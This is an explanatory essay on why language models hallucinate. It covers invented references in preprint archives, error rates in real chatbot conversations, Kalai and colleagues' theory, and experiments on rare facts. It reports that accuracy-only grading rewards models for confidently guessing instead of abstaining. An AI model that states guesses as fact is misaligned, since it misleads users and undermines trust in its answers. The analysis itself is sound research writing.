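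They first looked up each title in two large open databases, which contained 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a final search in Google Scholar found some of those.

An unmatched reference isn't necessarily an invention. Databases lack some real works and software mangles some titles, and both problems are older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate as a baseline and estimated the excess over it:

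invented share in a given month = unmatched share in that month − unmatched share in November 2022

Their statistical model also controls for the journals and other venues that papers cite. The method estimates the rate of invented references in a whole archive but can't identify which references are invented. As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive, and their results broadly agreed with the estimates.

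| Archive | Main subjects | Invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social sciences and law | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology (published articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024. If the trend continued through the end of 2025, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references that year. Most of the affected papers contain only a few, so the total can't be due to a handful of worthless manuscripts. Peer review removed few of the invented references. In bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of them remained in the published version.

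### Why SSRN's rate is higher

SSRN's rate is nearly five times that of arXiv, and it is tempting to conclude that models know less about social science. But a model's knowledge is only one of at least three influences on how many inventions reach an archive:

invented share = u × h × s

Here u is the share of references that authors take from a model, h is the share of those that the model has invented, and s is the share of invented references that authors fail to remove. Only h depends on the model's knowledge. If u, h and s were each 1.7 times as high on SSRN as on arXiv, the rate would be 4.9 times as high, the actual ratio. The same ratio would result if u alone were 4.9 times as high and models were equally reliable for both archives.

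Zhao and colleagues found that, across arXiv subfields, the share of invented references rises with signs of AI writing in abstracts. The correlation is 0.441, so differences in AI use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The true effect could be larger, since AI-writing detectors make mistakes and measurement error weakens correlations. There is no matching estimate for SSRN, so this result can't be used to adjust SSRN's rate of invented references.

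Computer science also had a high rate, which is hard to explain by gaps in the models' knowledge. In Naser's test, models were most reliable when citing papers on AI and language processing, which make up a large part of computer science. Researchers' heavy use of AI is a more plausible cause, and it may also explain the rate in the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues note that other research has found AI-assisted writing to be especially common in both fields.

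Inexperienced authors seem to miss more invented references. On SSRN, last-named authors whose papers contained invented references had published 73% fewer papers before 2023 than last-named authors on comparable papers without them. In PubMed Central, the gap was 27%. Screening by the archives explains less of the difference between them. In manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, 2.2% of references were invented, a higher share than SSRN's, but about 79% of invented references still got past the moderators. Without moderation, arXiv's rate would have been at most about 0.5%.

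Gaps in database coverage could also distort the comparison. Subtracting the baseline removes errors that stay constant over time, but not those that grow. Databases cover books and works in languages other than English less well, partly because fewer of them have DOIs. If SSRN papers began to cite more of these works, the unmatched share would rise even if nobody invented references. Holding venues constant reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

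Zhao, Wang and colleagues also treated the archives differently, according to their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. In PubMed Central, they found real articles from non-English journals among the unmatched references, so they excluded every venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This also removes invented references attributed to obscure or imaginary journals, which lowers PubMed Central's rate relative to SSRN's. For SSRN, reference lists were available for only 421,698 of 738,379 papers. Across all the archives, the researchers had to leave out the 18.2% of references that gave no title.

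Zhao and colleagues took all their social science papers from SSRN and all their mathematics, physics and computing papers from arXiv, so even with a perfect count, a difference between these fields could be a difference between archives. The researchers confirmed that invented references increased when they examined SSRN's social science papers separately. But SSRN now also hosts many medical papers, through partnerships with journals such as *The Lancet*, and comparing the two groups would be a better test of whether social science is the problem. The study has no separate category for the humanities, and it includes psychology in medicine.

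The study's data on author names are more informative about rarity. On arXiv, authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any known researcher. When they did match someone, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. Crediting Goldman instead of Ginet would be the same kind of error.

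### Errors in ordinary conversations

Most people who use a chatbot don't ask it for references. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) assessed both of the model's replies in each of 400 real conversations and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 replies. Its results by topic are evidence against the idea that models are weakest in the humanities.

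| Topic of the conversation | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% |
| Grammar and language correction | 40% |
| Science, physics and environment | 33% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Philosophy, definitions and legal concepts | 0% |

Ren and colleagues don't give the number of conversations on each topic, but the average across the 24 topics is about 17 conversations, or 33 replies. For a topic of that size, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap between mathematics and philosophy is too wide to be chance unless those topics had very few conversations.

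However, the conversations date from April to August 2023, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, produced 46% of them. GPT-4 produced about five of the 400. The high error rate in mathematics fits GPT-4's poor mathematics score on the Brazilian exam, but that rate is not a reliable measure of today's models.

Ren and colleagues' definition of a hallucination also affects the comparison. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contradicted known facts, contradicted itself or failed to answer the request. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes the drug instead, a reply that might contain nothing false. Of the 251 replies they marked as hallucinations, 157 contradicted known facts and 85 failed to answer the request.

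Three people with degrees in computing-related fields judged the first 200 conversations, and one of them judged the rest alone. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.591 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Judges with this background could easily spot a mistake in a sum but would be less likely to notice that a reply had credited an idea to the wrong philosopher.

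The conversations about philosophy probably contained few such errors. A program grouped the conversations by the similarity of their opening questions, and GPT-4o named each group from a list of typical words. The list for philosophy, definitions and legal concepts includes "meaning", "life", "universe", "legal", "offense" and "twins". Many of these users apparently asked about the meaning of life, and a judge can hardly mark an answer to that as false. The list for mathematics includes "prime", "equation" and "square", which suggest questions with one right answer. The list for dates includes "today", "current" and "yesterday", and a model without a clock or web access can only guess what day it is. The zero for philosophy is therefore weak evidence of how these models would have handled names, dates and attributions in the subject.

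## Theory: why a rare fact produces a confident error

In May 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. In a paper published through OpenAI that September, they used a theorem about pretraining to explain why a model gets such dates wrong, and an argument about grading to explain why it gives a date instead of answering "I don't know". The same four researchers restated both explanations in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

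### Generating true statements and recognising them

The plausible statements on a subject can be divided into valid statements (V) and errors (E). A base model assigns each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to the errors. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, so the model can't have copied its mistakes from that text.

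They compare generation with a yes-or-no task, in which the model has to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements are drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. A base model can do this task without extra training. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of these "is it valid" judgements that the model gets wrong, then

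err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the source of the training text.

The proof deals separately with errors the model accepts and valid statements it rejects. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the yes-or-no test. It gives each rejected valid statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. But if the model is calibrated, all the statements it rejects, including errors, must have the same total probability as they have in the source. The valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest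 goes to errors.

An invented poet's birthday shows the inequality at work. One date is right, 364 are wrong, and the model has never seen any of them linked to the poet, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, and the model rejects all 365 dates. In the yes-or-no test it is right about every false date and wrong about the true one every time, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The inequality gives

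err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%. By contrast, a model can learn the spelling pattern that separates "Greetings" from "Greatings", so its err_iiv is close to zero and the minimum error rate disappears.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose a model gave 60% of its probability to statements that make up 50% of the text. Scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, and pretraining consists of adjustments that improve predictions. A small δ is a weaker requirement than calibration in the usual sense, which has to hold at every level of confidence. The model in the example has a small δ even though it knows nothing about the poet.

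### Facts that appear only once

Turning this into a prediction about rare facts requires knowing how many facts a model has never seen. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such a quantity, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist records 100 birds and 12 of them are the only one of their species in the record, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 12%. This works because a bird removed from the record would belong to a species new to the other 99 only if that species appeared once.

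*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies the Good–Turing estimate to facts. Its example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. No rule determines whether such a statement is true. If half of all such posts appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model should fabricate about half of the posts of this kind that it generates.

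The 2025 paper extended this result to models that answer questions and can abstain. Its singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. If correct answers are arbitrary, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly sr, so the estimate is close to the best possible.

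Suppose the training text gives minor authors' birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that author's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%, so a calibrated base model that answers should get about 20% of such dates wrong. But with only 1,000 examples, the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate. The guarantee becomes useful for larger collections with the same singleton rate, as the table shows for a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0).

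| Birthday statements in training | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Error rate that some calibrated model can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 61% or less |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% or less |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% or less |

The model might memorise the birthdays of all 200 authors it saw once. Their number matters because it indicates how often a new question will concern an author whose birthday never appeared in the training text. The 20% figure assumes that users ask about authors in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Someone who asks only about the most obscure authors will ask about unseen ones much more often, and should expect more errors.

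*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports that, in controlled simulations, errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, as predicted. Deliberately making the model less well calibrated, by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

### Errors with other causes

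The singleton bound does not readily explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear several times, on the author's website, in a curriculum vitae and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons. In a 2024 talk, *When calibration goes awry*, Kalai again noted that the Good–Turing estimate is small for references even though models are notorious for inventing them.

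Kalai and colleagues attribute these inventions instead to the model representing the information poorly. A database built from the same training text would store the titles reliably, but a neural network has to fit them into parameters that also hold everything else it has learned. The singleton rate is only a minimum for the error rate, and a model can still lose a fact that appears five times. Such losses could explain why GPT-4o invented more references on less-studied disorders than on depression, although the theorem doesn't predict that difference.

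A poor model can also fail where there is a clear rule. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. More examples wouldn't help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words solves the problem. The same is true of sums and other answers that can be derived. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get "572 < 120523" wrong, so a better method can overcome such errors without training on every case.

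A model that answers "Goldman" to the fake-barn question is probably copying an error or a half-truth from its training text. OpenAI's 2025 paper lists this cause separately, as "garbage in, garbage out". The singleton bound doesn't cover it, because the theorem assumes error-free text.

### Why later training leaves errors in place

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that guesses gains about 10 points and makes about 90 false statements, while a model that abstains scores zero and makes no false statements.

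If a test gives no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, guessing is the better choice however small the chance of success. This is still true for a model that can search the web, whenever the search fails. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of 10. Its instructions allow a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations to score 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user might get 3 or 4.

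Choosing a model by accuracy alone can favor the one that makes more false statements. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower original score had come from abstaining more often.

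The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence level t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). A guess with a probability q of being right then earns, on average,

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

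| Chance of being right | Average score with a 3-point penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 10% | 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6 | Abstain |

The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Exams for people, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used penalties for wrong answers.

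In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalizing wrong answers would make a simple safeguard look worthwhile. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. For the scores with a penalty, the prompts stated the marking rule.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with 1-point penalty | Same, with safeguard |
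|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When scoring penalized wrong answers, the safeguard improved every score, even if the prompt left out the scoring rule, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule lets a model guess more in an exam and less elsewhere, but none of the four models did this well at high stakes. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below the zero that a program would get by always abstaining.

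The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule favours, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers optimising for accuracy. Measuring that would require knowing how they choose their training methods. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, which uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and gives partial credit for "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the argument about incentives, although the main results include competition mathematics, where a model may detect more easily that it can't answer than it would with an obscure date.

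### What follows for the disciplines

The theorem has no term for academic discipline, and in Kalai's talk, the domain affects the error rate only through the Good–Turing estimate. Two subjects with the same mix of questions and the same singleton rate should therefore have the same minimum error rate. That minimum is roughly the share of questions that ask for arbitrary facts multiplied by the singleton rate among those facts. The figures below are invented.

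| Invented test | Questions on arbitrary facts | Singleton rate among them | Approximate minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History: minor officials | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| History: capitals and famous rulers | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Chemistry: calculations | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Chemistry: obscure reference values | 80% | 25% | 20% |

Models would seem worse at history if we compared the first and third rows, but better if we compared the second and fourth. The theory therefore predicts a gap between the humanities and the sciences only if humanities questions more often require arbitrary facts, or facts that fewer documents record. It predicts the same confident errors about the heating value of coal coke as about a minor treaty. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from Kalai and Vempala's bound to study scientific discovery.

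Actual singleton rates by discipline would be hard to obtain. They require counting facts in the training text, where the same attribution can appear in many wordings, and most leading developers don't publish that text. Without these rates, the theory can explain a gap that tests have found but can't predict its size.

The theorem also fits some humanities questions poorly, because it assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and facts about the past constrain each other. A model that has never seen a poet's year of death may have learned that she published her last book in 1883 and that a friend mourned her in 1892. That leaves ten possible years, nine of them wrong, so the term 2/|E| is 2/9, or 22 percentage points, which would cancel a singleton rate of 20%. For the four-option questions in HiST-LLM, which have three wrong options each, the term is 2/3.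 The singleton bound therefore gives no useful minimum for most multiple-choice tests, including many that compare disciplines.

### Objections and extensions

The inequality allows a model to avoid every error by always replying "I don't know". Such a model gives all its probability to a reply that hardly ever follows these questions in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the minimum error rate falls to zero. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes a more useful exception, a program that answers using a fixed database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. The paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

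The bound doesn't apply directly to chatbots in use, because later training can change their calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Gemini 4 Carbon combines wide knowledge with few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. For such models, the theory explains why there is a tendency to invent answers, but how much of it remains depends on the later training.

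Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a base model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't prevent hallucination unless the model also stops producing anything new. One of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds weakened as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava show with their version that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

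This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for answers that can be derived. A model can work out an arithmetic answer that wasn't in its training data, but it can't work out a person's birthday that way.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies algorithms that see more and more examples of an unknown language and have to produce new valid ones. An algorithm that is allowed to keep making errors forever, even at a rate that falls toward zero, can handle some collections of languages that an algorithm that must eventually stop making errors cannot. Allowing a higher error rate extends the range further. Some hallucination may therefore be necessary for generality, but this advantage appears only for uncountably infinite collections of languages,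 and the result gives no estimate of error rates for names or dates.

The hardest objection for the humanities is that Kalai and Vempala's framework, as Das and Srivastava explain, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, whether or not it is true. A legend that the source often repeats would count as a fact, and a sound new reading of a poem would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper also sorts every reply into correct, incorrect or "I don't know", which it calls a "false trichotomy", so a biography with one wrong date counts as an error just as one with ten does.

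The penalty rule is also hard to apply where experts disagree about the right answer. A marker can deduct three points for a wrong birthday, but no one can say how likely it is that "Henry doesn't know that he sees a barn" is right, as the formula requires, because philosophers disagree about it. A good answer would set out the disagreement, but the formula has no score for doing so. The rule works for the names, dates and attributions that the humanities share with the sciences, but tests of interpretation need other criteria, such as the historians' detailed marking lists in ProHist-Bench.

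## Experiments on rare facts

Most leading developers keep their training text private, so outsiders can't count how often it mentions Carl Ginet. But some open models come with their training text, and researchers have used it to test whether a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how many documents contain that fact. Other researchers estimate rarity from the popularity of a film or a scholar, or compare models' answers to questions about obscure things with their answers to questions about invented ones.

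### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied two families of models whose training text is public. The BLOOM models had 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo models had 125 million to 20 billion. The researchers tested the models on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large collections of general-knowledge questions.

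To find the documents relevant to each question, the researchers ran an entity linker, a program that recognises mentions of people, places and things and matches each one to a database entry. Unlike a plain word search, it is designed to distinguish the city of Florence from a woman called Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

One question asks in what city the poet Dante was born. The researchers counted the documents that mention both Florence, the most common entity among the accepted answers, and Dante, the entity in the question that most often appears alongside Florence. A document can mention both without saying where Dante was born, so they also read one document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained the answer, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were not useful. A count of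 1,000 may therefore include only about 330 documents that answer the question.

The models answered from memory after seeing four sample questions with their answers. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents each in its training text, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents for every model tested. The pattern was similar on Natural Questions.

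The number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also predicted accuracy, because famous entities tend to appear alongside many others. But neither number predicted accuracy for questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A famous subject doesn't help much if the statement is rare, as with Ginet and the fake barns.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They used a set of Natural Questions, each answered by five people, and compared each person's answer with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the rare questions weren't more confusing. The result doesn't show that people remember rare facts well, because they had the source text in front of them.

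The researchers then tested for causation by deleting documents. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of English web pages. For each range of document counts, they picked 100 TriviaQA questions, removed every relevant document and trained a second model on the remaining text, about 70% of the original. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall but is unlikely to explain such a large loss.

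This is good evidence that models know common facts because many documents mention them, but it is less informative about rare facts. Neither model could answer many of the questions with few relevant documents, so deleting those documents made little difference. The researchers had also dropped every question for which they had counted no relevant documents, because they suspected linking errors. The singleton bound concerns questions whose answers never appeared in training, and the experiment left most of these out.

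### How much larger models help

Larger models did better on rare facts, but slowly. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the BLOOM models' accuracy followed the line

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

where a and b are constants, so each tenfold increase in size added the same number of percentage points. By extending the line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task.

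That number is very uncertain. The introduction to the same paper gives 10¹⁵, a thousand times fewer. The largest BLOOM model is about 2.5 orders of magnitude bigger than the smallest, and 10¹⁸ is almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest, so a small error in the slope of the line would change the estimate greatly.

Models have since improved a great deal on obscure questions without growing to anything like 10¹⁸ parameters. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA correctly from memory in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the original AA-Omniscience questions in September. Their developers don't publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, one of the largest open models of 2025, has about a trillion, a millionth of that number. The 10¹⁸ estimate assumed that only BLOOM's size would change. Kandpal and colleagues suggested that models might memorise more if developers repeated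 the training text more often or made training concentrate on facts.

Neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience sorts its questions by document count, so their scores can't show whether newer models depend less on frequency. Accuracy on common and rare facts may have risen together, leaving the gap between them about the same.

Kandpal and colleagues expected collecting more text to help little with rare facts. They ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others. Doubling the text might raise the count for a minor poet's birthplace from three documents to six, which would add very little accuracy because appreciable gains require tenfold increases.

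### Films, books and scholars

Mallen, Asai and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time and built the PopQA test. Kandpal and colleagues explain that this work used a subject's popularity on Wikipedia to estimate how often it appears in the training text. Accuracy again rose with popularity, and giving the model retrieved documents improved its answers about rare subjects. Popularity is much easier to measure than document counts, and it can be used even when the training text is secret. But it measures the fame of the subject, which is a poor guide in cases like the fake barns.

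Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) also used popularity to compare domains in *Head-to-Tail*. They generated 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, academic publications and general knowledge. They ranked the entries within each domain by popularity, using figures such as a film's number of votes. The "head" consists of the top entries that together account for a third of total popularity, the "torso" accounts for the next third, and the "tail" for the last. For films and other screen titles, the head has 767 entries and the tail has more than 7.5 million. They took the same number of questions from each group.

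The model was prompted to give a short answer, or "unsure" if it wasn't confident. Sun and colleagues define the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. The last column of the table instead gives wrong answers as a share of the questions that GPT-4 didn't get right.

| GPT-4 | Accuracy, head | Accuracy, torso | Accuracy, tail | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
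| Films | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% | 15.5% | ~27% |
| Books | 22.8% | 24.3% | 16.9% | 19.4% | ~25% |
| Academic publications | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% | 6.8% | ~8% |
| General knowledge | 47.6% | 36.5% | 27.3% | ~25% | ~40% |

GPT-4 had its lowest overall accuracy, 10.0%, on academic publications, but it also made the fewest false statements there because it usually answered "unsure". On general knowledge, it was much more accurate but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

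The table doesn't show whether domain affects accuracy independently of rarity, because its groups measure popularity only within each domain. GPT-4 did worse on the most popular academic entries than on the least popular entries in general knowledge, but the head of the academic domain contains more than 1.8 million articles, most of which are surely less well known than any of the 767 screen titles. Sun and colleagues attribute the low academic scores to the domain's low popularity. Testing this explanation would require one measure of rarity for all four domains, such as Kandpal and colleagues' document counts.

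The academic questions test arbitrary facts about scholars and their work, and one of the two databases they come from covers computing. One question is where Josef Kittler, a specialist in pattern recognition, received his doctorate. The correct answer is Cambridge, but GPT-4 answered the University of Surrey, where he has long been a professor.

GPT-4 also replaced a rare association with a common one in two other errors. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk instead of Stuart Woods. Palahniuk's better-known novel of the same title came out in 2001. GPT-4 also gave Balliol, which is next door to Trinity College, Oxford, as Trinity's sister college. The correct answer is Churchill College, Cambridge.

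*HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues, sorts hallucinations into three types. The model may get wrong something that its training text stated correctly, repeat a mistake from the text, or make something up. GPT-4's answer about *Choke* is the first type if the training text named Woods as the author, and the second if a page there credited his book to Palahniuk. No one can be sure without access to the text. Crediting the barns to Goldman is closer to the second type. The types call for different remedies, since correcting the training text does not help with a fact that the text already stated correctly.

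Accuracy also rose slowly with size among the open models in Sun and colleagues' study. Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters answered 8.7% of the tail questions and 25.9% of the head questions correctly, compared with 5.4% and 19.0% for the version with 7 billion. The version with 33 billion parameters did slightly better overall than the one with 65 billion, and Sun and colleagues concluded from this that a bigger model doesn't automatically know more. The result is close to what Kandpal and colleagues' line predicts, because doubling a model's size is less than a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

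Models did about as well on questions about unusual attributes, such as sister colleges, as on questions about common ones, with no consistent difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because models understand most attributes from their names, and because databases tend to record unusual attributes mainly for famous subjects.

### Why models guess

A base model predicts likely next words even when it is missing a fact. After "the novel was written by", those words are names, and if the right name is stored too weakly to stand out, the model produces another plausible name. It mostly learns to decline to answer in later training.

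Sun and colleagues' results show how much models differ in this respect.

| Model | Hallucination rate, head | Hallucination rate, tail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ~39% | ~20% |
| Llama 2 70B | ~36% | ~41% |
| LLaMA 33B | ~98% | ~97% |

LLaMA 33B, a base model, almost never answered "unsure", even though the prompt invited it to. GPT-4 gave that answer more often about obscure subjects than about famous ones, so it must have had some indication of which facts it lacked. Llama 2 gave it slightly less often about obscure subjects. Rarity lowers accuracy in all three models, but whether it also produces more false statements depends on the model.

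Training for conversation accounts for part of the difference. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B further trained for conversation, declined 28.2% of the questions, compared with 1.3% for LLaMA-13B. Wrong answers fell from 84.3% to 62.6% of all questions and correct answers fell from 14.4% to 9.2%, so declining more often removed about four wrong answers for every correct one.

The prompt can also affect how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying it is unsure. When Sun and colleagues stopped offering "unsure" as an answer, ChatGPT's rate of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points in a sample of 150 questions. In another test, they kept the option but changed the answered example in the prompt to match the type of question, so that a question about a book's author followed an example about another book's author. On tail questions, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 15.4%,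 and its rate of wrong answers rose from 10.5% to 20.2%. With the original example, it had answered "unsure" to some questions it could answer correctly, but about 62% of the additional answers were wrong, compared with about 46% on head questions.

### Obscure things and invented things

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model needs some familiarity with a subject before it guesses. The test used 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, science and research papers. The arts and research papers each had 50 questions about real but obscure items and 50 with the same wording about invented ones. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the painter Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work by Aisha K. Belmonte. The obscure papers all have fewer than 50 citations.

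Models gave false answers much more often about the obscure items than about the invented ones, where they were more likely to decline to answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented titles leave no consistent trace in the training text, while real but obscure ones often leave a slight one. A few gallery pages could make Karmakar's name seem familiar to a model that hasn't learned the size of a painting. The model then has some chance of guessing correctly, and tests that reward only right answers encourage guessing. In a similar example from OpenAI, a model that has learned a little Māori has more trouble identifying what it hasn't learned.

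Historians who test a chatbot by asking about a made-up treaty could therefore be falsely reassured, because the model may decline to answer that question and still invent the terms of a real but minor treaty.

Fan and colleagues also found that hallucination didn't seem to depend on the field. This is the most direct evidence on whether rarity or discipline matters, but with 50 questions in a group, the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points. The history, geography and science questions also mix "extremely obscure" facts with invented ones. The published examples are about the archivist of Port-Lys in 1564, the height of Mount Everbriar and a protein called Translocase-Z. The mountain and the protein are invented, and Port-Lys appears to be too. The comparison of history with science may therefore mainly show how well models recognise invented facts.

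Only the arts and research papers have a separate set of real, obscure items. The questions about these items ask for arbitrary facts, such as a painting's size or a paper's DOI. The results suggest that models are no more reliable on little-cited scientific papers than on little-known paintings. They don't show how models would compare on typical questions from the two fields, because more of the scientific questions would have answers that a model could derive.

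With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 declined many more questions, especially those about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline fewer. Reasoning can apparently either help a model detect that it lacks a fact or lead it to answer anyway.

Fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from sample answers, can make the problem worse. Lin and colleagues (2024), cited by Fan and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on human-labelled answers can make a model less factual when those answers contain knowledge that is new to it. One plausible reason is that a model trained to reproduce the birthplace of a poet it has barely encountered also learns to state birthplaces it hasn't stored. Song and colleagues (2025), also cited by Fan and colleagues, warn that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

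### Rare facts within one discipline

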